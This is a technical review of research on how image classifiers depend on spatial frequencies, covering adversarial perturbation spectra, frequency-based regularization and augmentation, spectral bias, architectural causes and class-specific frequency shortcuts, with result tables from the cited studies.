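Yin and colleagues found that perturbations made against an ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, which gave them much more high-frequency content than a photograph has. Perturbations made against an adversarially trained network were mostly at low frequencies, like photographs themselves. Yin and colleagues also argue that removing high frequencies can't be a reliable defence, since an ordinary network is vulnerable at nearly all frequencies and an attacker can use those that remain.

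*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most influenced the output of networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. High frequencies had the most influence on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, and adversarial training shifted that influence to lower frequencies. For the other two datasets, low to middle frequencies had the most influence even before adversarial training. The pattern held for other architectures and picture sizes, so the difference seems to come from the data.

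When the researchers limited attacks to one frequency at a time, high-frequency attacks worked best on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and low-frequency ones on the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies without reversing which attacks worked better. These results limit a finding summarised in the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), that adversarial training leaves networks more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. Adversarial training may instead improve robustness less at low frequencies than at high ones.

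Maiya and colleagues' "low" frequencies include some fairly high ones, however. They number 64 frequencies within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG compression does, and count roughly the first half as low. That half includes waves as short as 2.7 pixels, far outside the range of Yin and colleagues' main ImageNet maps. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) similarly points out that much of what earlier researchers called high frequency falls in the middle when frequencies are divided more finely, into four bands.

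The best explanation for the varied results is that an attack usually follows the gradient, the direction that raises the loss fastest. The perturbation therefore contains the frequencies to which that network is most sensitive. Krishnamachari and colleagues confirmed this by changing the networks. When they trained a network to be sensitive mainly to middle frequencies, the perturbations against it were concentrated there too. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also concludes that a perturbation's frequencies depend on both the dataset and the network's bias.

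The attack procedure also affects the perturbation's spectrum. A common type of attack changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down. This turns a smooth wave into one with abrupt steps, which contain high frequencies. Some of the fine detail in a measured perturbation may therefore come from this rule rather than from a weakness of the network.

### Penalising sensitivity during training

Because the gradient measure is cheap to calculate, Krishnamachari and colleagues could build it into training. Their method, Fourier regularization, minimises

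classification loss + λ · (penalty on unwanted sensitivity)

The penalty that steers a network towards low frequencies is the share of gradient power above a third of the highest frequency along an axis. Another version rewards a network for spreading its sensitivity evenly over all the frequency rings. λ is the penalty's weight.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them on mildly corrupted images. The table shows accuracy with λ = 1 for the low-frequency version and λ = 0.5 for the even version.

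| Pictures | Ordinary | Steered to low frequencies | Spread evenly | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.6% | 83.8% | 88.5% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| Defocus blur | 59.2% | 71.5% | 65.8% | 38.8% | 58.4% |
| Motion blur | 71.4% | 76.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| Snow | 46.8% | 54.2% | 58.2% | 47.4% | 50.3% |
| Fog | 44.6% | 46.7% | 59.7% | 35.0% | 13.7% |
| Lowered contrast | 40.9% | 46.6% | 53.0% | 27.1% | 18.5% |
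| JPEG compression | 74.1% | 75.5% | 78.1% | 71.4% | 79.0% |

Steering the network toward low frequencies helped most with blur, as expected, and did not reduce accuracy on foggy or low-contrast images. A low-frequency bias therefore does not always cause the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found. Noise training, however, lowered accuracy on defocus blur by 20 points. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so a network can become robust to one without the other, even though both count as high-frequency damage.

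Spreading sensitivity evenly gave the best results overall, but the results depend on λ. At λ = 1, the same method scored 40.5% on fog, below the ordinary network. Krishnamachari and colleagues recommend the smallest λ that produces the intended profile, and researchers can choose it without seeing any damaged pictures. Their comparison leaves out noise, the type of damage for which Yin and colleagues found the clearest effect.

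On CIFAR-10, which has small pictures, steering the network to low frequencies reduced clean accuracy from 94.9% to 87.1%, and spreading its sensitivity evenly across frequencies reduced it to 87.9%. When heavy low-pass filtering removed fine detail, the low-frequency network scored 78.3%, compared with 18.6% for the ordinary network. But it scored lower on pictures cut into four squares and rearranged, 43.2% compared with 66.5%. Rearranging destroys the overall layout but keeps local detail, so the penalty seems to have changed which information the network relies on, not only its gradient.

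### Training on waves

Another approach is to train a network on the same kind of waves that a heat map uses. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added these waves to AugMix, a method that blends several randomly transformed copies of a picture. On CIFAR-10, this greatly reduced errors throughout the heat map. Improvement is likely when the training and test disturbances are so similar, so other kinds of damage are a harder test.

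Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024) test this in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* by adding a wave of random frequency, direction and strength to each colour channel of the training pictures. The network trains on both these striped pictures and ordinary ones, and the total loss is the average of the two losses. If the network rescales its outputs using averages over the training pictures, it keeps separate averages for the two kinds.

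| Test pictures | ResNet-50 without waves | ResNet-50 with waves | ResNet-18 without waves | ResNet-18 with waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.6% | 76.5% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet-C | 39.2% | 46.2% | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| Ten further corruptions | 39.9% | 47.6% | 34.8% | 41.7% |
| Corruptions that take account of 3D shape | 41.2% | 46.2% | 34.9% | 37.1% |

Training with waves improved accuracy on corruptions that don't look like stripes, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. It also helped when combined with other methods. Adding waves to PRIME, which trains on a mixture of random transformations, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 49.2% to 53.9%. These results are averages, so accuracy could still have dropped on particular corruptions, like the drop Yin and colleagues found for fog.

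On large photographs, most of the method's improvement depended on how the network learned from the striped pictures. When Vaish and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on striped pictures without the separate averages and second loss, its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 33.3%, barely above the original 32.9%, and its clean accuracy fell to 66.7%. On the smaller pictures of CIFAR-10-C, the same simplified method still raised accuracy from 73.7% to 83.3%, compared with 88.2% for the full method.

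*FastDINOv2* (2025) tested a frequency-based training schedule whose first stage emphasises coarse image content. Errors fell considerably at low to middle frequencies, and also in parts of the middle and high range, but the network became more vulnerable in a band between middle and high frequencies. Researchers also use heat maps to evaluate methods that don't target frequency. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses them to compare CIFAR-10 networks with most of their weights removed, and reports smaller average losses for its own method. It leaves a systematic Fourier test on larger images to future research.

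### Combining two specialists

Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, trained one network to handle high-frequency damage and another to handle low-frequency damage, both starting from AugMix. Averaging the two networks' predictions might give the benefits of both.

The high-frequency specialist trained on pictures with noise and blur. It also had a penalty on rapid changes in the outputs of its first layer. If x(i, j) is a unit's output at row i and column j, the penalty adds up

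|x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|

over all positions and units. An output map that alternates at every position gets a large penalty and a smooth one gets a small penalty. The low-frequency specialist trained on pictures with altered contrast. The table gives errors on 100 ImageNet classes, where lower is better.

| Network | Error on clean pictures | Error on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
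| AugMix alone | 11.8% | 40.9% |
| AugMix with contrast changes | 11.8% | 39.1% |
| AugMix with noise and blur | 13.2% | 32.5% |
| AugMix with noise, blur and the penalty | 16.0% | 31.5% |
| Two networks, each trained with noise, blur and contrast changes | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| The two specialists | 11.7% | 25.9% |

Saikia and colleagues highlight an improvement of 13.2 points over two plain AugMix networks. The pair trained with noise, blur and contrast changes is a fairer comparison, because each network in it saw all the types of damage that the specialists split between them. Against that pair, specialisation still reduced errors on damaged pictures by 3.1 points, though it raised errors on clean ones by 0.7. Most of the 13.2 points therefore came from the additional training pictures.

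The first-layer penalty reduced errors on high-frequency corruptions but raised them on fog, brightness and contrast. Contrast training reduced errors on fog, frost, brightness and some noise, but raised them on blur. Its improvement on fog seems to conflict with the fog-noise experiment, where low-frequency training made performance on fog worse. The two results are compatible if fog resembles lowered contrast more than it resembles random low-frequency noise.

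ImageNet-C includes both Gaussian noise and lowered contrast, so the specialists had trained on corruptions similar to some of those in the test. Photographs of roads in actual bad weather avoid this problem. After further training on clear driving scenes, the specialists had an error of 17.7% in fog, compared with 19.0% for a pair trained with AugMix and another varied method. The specialists' error was also lower in snow, at 10.6% compared with 13.5%, but only slightly lower in rain, at 10.6% compared with 10.8%. When the networks also had to locate objects, the specialists did much better than the other pair in snow and slightly worse in fog and rain.

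### Does frequency bias predict robustness?

These experiments each change a few networks. To see whether a general rule holds, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 networks that differed in how they were trained but all had the ResNet-50 architecture. They calculated

frequency bias = average over four cut-offs of (accuracy on filtered pictures / accuracy on clean pictures)

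Low-frequency bias was measured with low-pass filters and high-frequency bias with high-pass filters. The cut-offs ranged from about 11 to 44 cycles per image, or wavelengths of 20 to 5 pixels. These tests measure what the network can do with one part of the spectrum, which a heat map does not.

Across all 48 networks, a stronger low-frequency bias correlated with better resistance to adversarial attacks, but not with better accuracy on clean pictures, common corruptions or drawings. Adversarial training strengthens low-frequency bias. One adversarially trained network scored 66% under a weak attack and 39% on ImageNet-C, compared with 18% and 41% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The network with the strongest low-frequency performance was instead trained on two kinds of varied, altered pictures, and it scored 40% under the same attack and 60% on ImageNet-C.

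More surprisingly, networks with a high-frequency bias, meaning they could recognise at least some pictures from high frequencies alone, tended to do better on clean pictures, corrupted pictures and drawings, but worse under adversarial attack. The benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point. These results suggest that discarding fine detail entirely is a mistake, but they don't show that fine detail is enough for classification, since even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only 9% of the high-pass pictures on average.

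The width of the band in which noise disrupts a network, which Subramanian and colleagues had linked to robustness, was not a reliable predictor either. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias they tested explains how well a network copes with new pictures. They also found that some relationships differed between adversarially trained networks and the rest, so a correlation within one group could disappear or reverse in another.

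Gavrikov and Keuper's study can't rule out a causal effect of frequency use, because the training methods also changed many other things. A network could also gain from high frequencies by learning a shortcut, such as a fine pattern that happens to be common in one class. Gavrikov and Keuper consider this possible but point out that the same shortcut would have to work on several very different test sets. Krishnamachari and colleagues' penalty is closer to a causal test. It changed accuracy on damaged pictures, but the best version depended on the dataset and the type of damage.

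More recent work also finds that the data matter. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that removing high-frequency components usually had little effect on accuracy under conditions that differ from training, such as fog and blur, but had a larger effect for CIFAR-10 and TextileNet, a set of textile pictures. In models that combine pictures with text, the prompt may matter too. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* finds that a prompt's wording changes which frequencies the model's attention favours, so the same model's frequency bias can differ between questions.

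## Where does a network's preference for some frequencies come from?

Networks of the same design can become most sensitive to fine waves after training on CIFAR-10 and to coarse ones after training on images of house numbers. Researchers have proposed four causes of such preferences: the spectrum of the training images, the order in which networks learn patterns, the way layers combine neighbouring positions, and small sets of frequencies that happen to identify a class. The evidence is strongest where researchers changed one of these factors and kept the others the same.

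### The spectrum of the training images

Coarse waves have much more contrast than fine ones in ordinary photographs. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) argue in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* that this can make a network more sensitive to coarse waves. Their theory describes a simplified network with no ReLU and with filters as wide as the picture. Each filter multiplies each wave by a number specific to that wave, like the gain of the blur kernel described earlier. In the simplest case, the whole network therefore has one weight for each wave, and the size of that weight is the network's sensitivity to that wave.

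Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A large weight costs the same for any wave, but it reduces the training error less if the wave is faint. With one layer, the problem becomes ridge regression, a standard statistical method, and Godfrey and colleagues obtain

weight with penalty ≈ s / (s + λ) · weight without penalty

Here, s is how much the wave's strength varies across the training images, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The formula assumes that different waves vary almost independently, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10.

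With two layers, the weight on a wave is a product ab, and the penalty applies to a² + b². For a product of size v, the penalty is smallest when both factors have size √v, which makes it 2v. The penalty therefore grows in proportion to the weight rather than its square, and it can push a weak wave's weight all the way to zero.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers: s = 1/k² for a wave of k cycles per image, λ = 0.01, and a weight of 1 for every wave before the penalty.

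| Cycles per image | Weight kept with one layer | Weight kept with two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 30 | 10% | 0% |

If real networks behave similarly, their sensitivity should follow the spectrum of their training images, and follow it more closely with more layers or more weight decay. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 and on a copy with about a quarter of the waves, the coarsest ones, removed, then measuring how much each wave affected the outputs. In networks with ReLU and full-width filters, removing the coarse waves shifted sensitivity towards the middle frequencies, and both depth and weight decay brought sensitivity closer to the spectrum of the images, as predicted.

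Networks with small filters only partly matched the theory's predictions. VGG networks trained on ordinary pictures were generally less sensitive to finer waves, as predicted. Those trained on the filtered copy were still sensitive to the coarsest waves, even though their training images contained none. This sensitivity was probably not left over from the random starting weights, because most untrained networks responded about equally to all frequencies, and many responded less to coarse waves than the trained ones did. Godfrey and colleagues suspect the cause is ReLU, small filters and pooling, which their theory leaves out.

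In ResNets, the expected effects of depth and weight decay did not appear. The theory also failed for AlexNets trained with a contrastive objective, which pulls the outputs for matching pictures together and spreads outputs evenly over a sphere. These networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, although their training images had most of their power at low frequencies. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that low frequencies would otherwise dominate the outputs, so the network has to amplify high frequencies to spread the outputs.

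Another experiment shows that a wave's power matters less than how well the wave predicts the label. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained networks on damaged copies of CIFAR-10 and found that severe noise made the networks more sensitive to low frequencies, even though noise adds power at high frequencies. Ridge regression gives the same result. If noise adds variance n to a wave without helping to predict the label, the share of the weight that remains is s/(s + n + λ). At 10 cycles in the example above, n = 0.08 would reduce that share from 50% to 10%.

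On undamaged CIFAR-10 pictures, Krishnamachari and colleagues found the highest sensitivity at high frequencies, which seems to contradict the VGG results. Part of the difference comes from the measurements, because Godfrey and colleagues averaged the power of all waves at a given frequency, while Krishnamachari and colleagues added it up. A ring at 15 cycles contains about three times as many waves as one at 5 cycles, so even if the power per wave halves between them, the total rises by about half. Krishnamachari and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 rather than a VGG network.

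Filtering the training images or adding noise to them is a controlled change, so these experiments are good evidence that training images affect a network's frequency sensitivity. That sensitivity matches the frequency spectrum of the training images only for some architectures and objectives.

### Spectral bias and the order of learning

Neural networks tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Rahaman and colleagues named this tendency in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), and Xu and colleagues call it the frequency principle. For example, a network trained to reproduce sin(x) + sin(20x) usually learns sin(x) first.

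It is tempting to conclude that image classifiers must learn coarse image detail first, but "frequency" has a different meaning here. It describes how often a network's output rises and falls as its input changes. Two functions of a picture show the difference:

- x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + …, which adds up the pixels of a row with alternating signs, depends only on the finest wave. Its output rises in a straight line as that wave gets stronger, so it is a slowly varying function.
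- sin(100 · mean brightness) depends only on the coarsest property of the picture, but rises and falls many times as the picture gets brighter.

Spectral bias should make the first function easier to learn, even though it uses the finest detail in the picture.

A separate effect of training does favour coarse image waves. For linear regression trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure of repeated small corrections, Godfrey and colleagues give a formula that in this setting becomes

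share of the final weight learned by time t = 1 − e^(−s·t)

If s is again 1/k², the network takes 100 times as long to learn the weight for a 10-cycle wave as for a 1-cycle wave. This fits the earlier finding that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 used coarse patterns first. But the same network showed no such order when trained with shuffled labels, even though the spectrum of the pictures was the same. The coarse waves must therefore also help predict the label, because their strength alone does not explain the order.

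In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) used artificial images to test the order of learning more directly. They divided the spectrum of a 32-pixel picture into four bands and made four datasets, each with four classes. In each dataset, one class contained waves from a single band, and the other classes contained waves from three or four bands. The single band was the lowest in one dataset, the highest in another, and a middle band in the other two.

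A ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, including the one where that class contained only the highest frequencies. So nothing built into a classifier forces it to learn low image frequencies first. The single-band class was also the simplest to recognise, which supports the conclusion of Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues that networks first learn whatever separates the classes most easily.

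Their evidence from photographs is weaker. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, where zebra pictures have unusually strong middle and high frequencies and hummingbird pictures are weak at almost all frequencies. Early in training, the network had higher precision for zebras than for other classes (more of its "zebra" predictions were correct) and higher recall for hummingbirds (it correctly classified a larger share of the hummingbird pictures). Either score can be high for a class the network has not learned well. For instance, a network that predicts "hummingbird" too often will correctly classify most of the hummingbird pictures. Both classes also differ from the others in ways besides their spectra.

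### Small filters

Most convolutional filters are only a few pixels wide. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that this pushes networks towards high frequencies, because a narrow filter cannot select a narrow range of frequencies.

A filter with only a few weights has trouble isolating a low frequency. For example, the three weights (1, −√2, 1) block an 8-pixel wave and keep 43% of a 16-pixel wave, but they multiply the finest wave by −3.4. A filter as wide as the picture could keep only the 16-pixel wave. Even a filter that treats all waves equally has most of its energy at high frequencies, because most of the waves a picture can contain are fine ones.

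Ortega Caro and colleagues narrowed the filters in small networks trained on CIFAR-10 from 32 pixels to 3 and found that a larger share of the weights' energy moved to high frequencies. Adding layers strengthened the effect. Adversarial perturbations against the networks with narrow filters also contained more high frequencies. The effect was much weaker when each position had its own narrow filter, so it depends on a convolution's shared weights as well as its small window.

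They then planted a faint pattern in every training and test picture, a different one for each class. The patterns contained only low, only middle or only high frequencies. The table shows the accuracy of networks with three hidden layers and no ReLU, which score about 40% or less on ordinary CIFAR-10.

| Connections | Low-frequency pattern | Middle-frequency pattern | High-frequency pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
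| Narrow filters, shared across positions | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Full-width filters, shared across positions | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Narrow filters, separate for each position | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Every pixel connected to every unit | 100% | 46% | 41% |

All four networks used the coarse pattern, but only the one with ordinary narrow convolutions made much use of the finer ones. The patterns had different strengths, so results cannot be compared across frequency bands. Within each band, however, every network was given the same pattern, so the differences between networks are strong evidence that architecture affects which frequencies a network uses.

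The data can cancel that effect. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful fine detail, the perturbations looked similar for all the architectures. VGG networks also have narrow filters, yet Godfrey and colleagues found that they were generally less sensitive to finer waves when trained on ordinary photographs. Narrow filters seem to make fine detail easier for a network to use without necessarily making the network prefer it.

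### Downsampling

Convolutional networks also reduce the number of positions as they go deeper, which can make fine waves look like coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. If a layer keeps every second value of 1, −1, 1, −1, the result is 1, 1, which looks like a uniform area. Shifting the picture by one pixel gives −1, −1 instead. Later layers receive the same values that a real change in brightness could produce, so fine detail can affect units that appear to respond only to coarse patterns.

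Blurring before downsampling would prevent this, because the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) reduces the finest wave to zero. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) note that even averaging over 2 by 2 positions makes convolutional networks more accurate and more robust. But they attribute the benefit to combining neighbouring outputs, which makes training easier and results more stable. The improvement is therefore only weak evidence that aliasing causes a preference for high frequencies. A more direct test would compare the same network's sensitivity to each frequency with and without the blur.

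### Self-attention

In a vision transformer, self-attention replaces the values at each patch with a weighted average over all patches. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the averaging tends to smooth out differences between patches. Suppose two patches have the values 3 and 1, and each takes 70% of its own value and 30% of the other's. The new values are 2.4 and 1.6, and after another round they are 2.16 and 1.84. The mean stays at 2 while the difference shrinks by 60% each time.

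Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, prove that repeated self-attention always ends in a uniform result if nothing counteracts it. Transformers counteract it mainly by adding a layer's input to its output, as ResNets do. In the example, the first round would give 5.4 and 2.6 with this addition. The difference would grow from 2 to 2.8, but would still fall by 30% relative to the mean.

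The proof has little bearing on fine detail in the original picture, because the smoothing acts on differences between patches, and detail within a patch can survive it. In the proof, "high frequency" includes even a gradual change from one side of the image to the other. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested a way to counteract the smoothing, using a trainable factor that amplifies the part of self-attention that is not a plain average. Together with a related method, it raised accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points. The smoothing therefore lowers accuracy, but only slightly in the transformers they tested.

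Park and Kim measured the smoothing in a trained transformer. Self-attention almost always weakened high frequencies in the layers' outputs, except in the early layers, where it strengthened them. The ordinary layers between the attention steps also strengthened them. The early-layer result is consistent with the proof, which concerns the result of many repetitions and allows a single step to increase differences.

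It is harder to tell whether self-attention makes a classifier depend less on fine image detail. Park and Kim found that, after similar training, a ResNet was harmed most by high-frequency noise and a transformer by low-frequency noise. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that tests on low-pass filtered ImageNet photographs also show convolutional networks depending more on high frequencies than transformers do. But Krishnamachari and colleagues found that an ImageNet transformer was sensitive to extremely small changes at middle and high frequencies.

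These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of self-attention, because a transformer and a ResNet also differ in how they divide the picture and combine information between layers. Ortega Caro and colleagues changed one part of a transformer at a time. On CIFAR-10, smaller patches led to higher-frequency adversarial perturbations. Giving each patch its own input weights, instead of sharing them across the picture, led to lower-frequency ones. Both changes affected the first layer but not self-attention, so some of the difference between transformers and convolutional networks probably comes from how their first layers process the pixels. The perturbations for all the transformers had lower frequencies than those for a ResNet-18, but the attacks still succeeded on more than 99% of pictures.

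### Frequency shortcuts

A network can also prefer different frequencies for different classes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues call a small set of frequencies a shortcut if a network can recognise a class from it alone. To find such sets, they removed one frequency at a time from the pictures of a class and recorded how much the network's loss increased. They kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal increased the loss most and filtered out the rest.

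The table shows results for three of the ten ImageNet classes. The first number is the share of the class's filtered pictures that the network recognised. The second is the share of other pictures, filtered the same way, that it wrongly assigned to the class.

| Network and training | Siamese cat | Zebra | Container ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% / 4% | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 22% / 1% | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% |
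| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 34% / 3% | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% |
| ResNet-18 with altered textures | 98% / 55% | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 42% / 4% | 16% / 5% | 70% / 23% |
| VGG16 | 66% / 4% | 6% / 5% | 70% / 42% |

For other classes, such as wagons, the selected frequencies were nearly useless. Changing the training pictures changed which classes had shortcuts, even with the same network. Altering textures removed the zebra shortcut and strengthened a shape-based one for Siamese cats.

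Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues treat a high rate of false answers as a sign of a shortcut, because the selected frequencies then make other objects look like members of the class. Another possible explanation is that a network has to give some answer to a heavily filtered picture, and "container ship" may simply be VGG16's default. The 80% for Siamese cats, with only 4% false answers, is more convincing evidence that the frequencies carry information about the class.

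They also argue that shortcuts stop networks from learning more meaningful features. When they tested the networks on related classes drawn or sculpted in various styles, the ResNet-18 assigned only 3% of horses to the zebra class, compared with an average of 37% for the ten classes. They conclude that the network learned stripes instead of the animal's shape. But the low rate for horses is arguably correct, since horses are not zebras.

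Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, improved the search by testing frequencies in groups. Their method tries many random combinations of large blocks of the spectrum, keeps the ones that work best for a class, and repeats the search inside them with smaller blocks. Each of six rounds keeps 60% of the remaining frequencies, leaving about 5% at the end. With the selected frequencies, a ResNet-18 recognised 88% of airliners and 90% of oxen, compared with 8% and 2% for the older method. The older method missed these cases because it removed frequencies one at a time, while the network uses them in combination.

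Five searches on CIFAR-10 selected different sets of frequencies for aeroplanes, which produced similar stripes at different angles. The shortcut is therefore better described as a visual feature than as a fixed list of frequencies.

On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, very strong shortcuts were rare, and only "window screen" exceeded 90% accuracy with the selected frequencies alone. A ResNet-18 recognised 94% of the window-screen pictures when they were filtered to those frequencies but only 66% of the complete pictures, so the other frequencies often caused errors. Fine mesh is also a property of window screens, and a person might use it to recognise them too.

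Classes with shortcuts generally did better than other classes on ordinary photographs, on common corruptions and under a simple adversarial attack. They did worse on a set of cartoons, paintings and other artwork, which lack the usual textures. These are correlations across classes, and a class with a distinctive texture may be easier to recognise for other reasons. A transformer with some convolutional layers had the most shortcuts of the four networks tested, but it scored 58% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49% for a ResNet-50 that was about equally accurate on clean pictures. Relying on a shortcut evidently doesn't prevent a network from learning other features.

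Ortega Caro and colleagues ran a controlled test, which photographs alone can't provide, by adding a faint class-specific pattern to images, scattered across a fifth of the frequencies. The accuracy of a network with ReLU and narrow filters rose from 57% to 99%, while that of a fully connected network given the same images rose only from 49% to 60%. How much a network used this shortcut in the data therefore depended on its architecture.

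## Do the detectors explain how classifiers use high frequencies?

The evidence that image classifiers use high frequencies by means of high-low frequency detectors is weak. Some units in classifiers compare fine detail with coarse, and classifiers often lose accuracy when fine detail is removed, but "high frequency" often refers to different wavelengths in these two lines of research. The detectors also respond to a difference between neighbouring regions, while most Fourier tests change the whole image evenly.

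### Two meanings of "high frequency"

Wang and colleagues mostly discuss waves shorter than about 2.7 pixels (more than 12 cycles across a 32-pixel picture). In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) use "high frequency" to mean 56 to 112 cycles per image, or waves 4 to 2 pixels long in a 224-pixel photograph.

The corresponding range for the detectors is unknown. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives the wavelengths in its test of the HF-factor only as fractions of the input image's width, from the full width down to a tenth. If the test images were 224 pixels wide, the usual size for InceptionV1, the shortest wavelength would be about 22 pixels. That seems too long, because a conv2d2 unit's receptive field is 19 pixels wide and could not cover a full cycle. The test images may have been smaller, since convolutional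 layers can process images of any size. In a 60-pixel image, the shortest wavelength would be 6 pixels.

Lens blur gives a rough idea of the range. In the earlier example of a bird in front of a hedge, the blur left an 8-pixel wave with 82% of its contrast and a 4-pixel wave with 40%. A detector that responds to this moderate blur in a 224-pixel photograph probably needs inputs that respond to waves of around 4 pixels, which would overlap with Shao and colleagues' high-frequency octave. However, this is inferred from optics, and the photographs that activate the detectors most may be blurrier.

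The overlap with CIFAR-10 experiments is harder to judge because the images are so small. A pattern on a bird's wing that counts as high-frequency in a thumbnail could count as low-frequency for a detector applied to the full-size photograph. InceptionV1's detectors also have receptive fields 43 pixels wide, which is wider than a CIFAR-10 image. Schubert and colleagues do not report on any network trained on CIFAR-10.

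### A local comparison and a wave across the whole picture

A Fourier wave has the same frequency and strength everywhere, so on a blank picture it would barely excite a detector. On a photograph, the effect depends on what is already there. A simplified version of the detector formula can show this:

output = ReLU( (HF − LF on the left) − (HF − LF on the right) )

Suppose an image has a sharp bird on the left and a blurred hedge on the right, and we add noise fine enough to affect only the HF-factor. The numbers in this example are invented. The LF-factor's response stays at 0.2 on the bird and 0.6 on the hedge. The strengths of unrelated fine patterns combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so noise of strength 1 raises an HF response of 1 to about 1.41.

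| Change to the picture | HF on bird | HF on hedge | Detector for detail on the left | Detector for detail on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Noise of strength 1 everywhere | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Blur everywhere that removes 80% of fine detail | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Noise of strength 1 on the hedge only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Noise of strength 2 on the hedge only | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
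| Noise of strength 1 on the bird only | 1.41 | 0.10 | 1.71 | 0 |

These are predictions from the weights, and Schubert and colleagues did not test them. Uniform noise weakens the response because it adds proportionally more detail to the smooth side. Uniform blur weakens it by removing detail from the sharp side. The same amount of noise weakens the response more when it covers only the hedge, because it adds detail to the smooth side without adding any to the bird.

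Stronger noise makes the hedge the more detailed side, so the detector with the opposite polarity starts to fire. Boundary detectors such as unit 345 mostly ignore polarity, so their frequency cue should be weakest at a moderate noise level and recover as the noise gets stronger. General damage from noise would more likely keep growing, so a dip and recovery at the outline would be good evidence that the high-low frequency detectors were responsible.

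The same formula gives the best argument that the detectors are linked to classifiers' use of high frequencies. A high-pass filter removes most of the coarse content, but the bird still has more fine detail than the hedge. With both LF responses at zero, the detector's output is 1.00 − 0.10, or 0.90. The detectors could therefore help a network find an object's outline in a picture that looks nearly black to a person. Yin and colleagues found that networks trained and tested on severely high-pass filtered ImageNet pictures can exceed 50% accuracy, so such pictures contain plenty of usable information.

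However, a network can use high-frequency information without high-low frequency detectors. High-pass filtering preserves sharp outlines, which ordinary edge detectors can find. Units that respond to fur or feathers can also help identify an animal without comparing its texture to the background. The 50% figure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Heat maps of individual layers

Ordinary Fourier heat maps show only the final error of the whole network. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues also map how much each wave changes the output of intermediate layers. For layer h and wave (i, j), they calculate

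Z(h, i, j) = average over pictures of ‖output of layer h on the original − output of layer h on the picture with the wave‖

The vertical bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences over every unit and position in the layer. Yin and colleagues made these maps for five CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. One was trained normally, and the other four were each trained with one of random noise, adversarial attacks, fog noise or AutoAugment. They mapped each network's first convolutional layer, its three main groups of later layers, and its final class scores.

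Comparing these maps from layer to layer can show where a network begins to suppress or amplify a wave, which an error map cannot do. But the measure combines all the units in a layer. If every unit in a layer of 256 changed by the same amount, leaving out fifteen of them would lower the total by only 3%. A small family of units could therefore behave very differently from the rest without visibly affecting the map. Repeating the calculation for only the fifteen detectors in InceptionV1 would test the prediction that they respond weakly to uniform waves.

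### The frequency tuning of single units

Kong, Margalit and colleagues measured the preferred frequency of individual units in ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022). They used Gabor patches (small areas of stripes that fade out at the edges) with ten frequencies, ten orientations and ten phases, and took the peak of each unit's tuning curve as its preferred frequency. In each network, they studied the layer whose outputs best predicted the responses of neurons in macaque V1.

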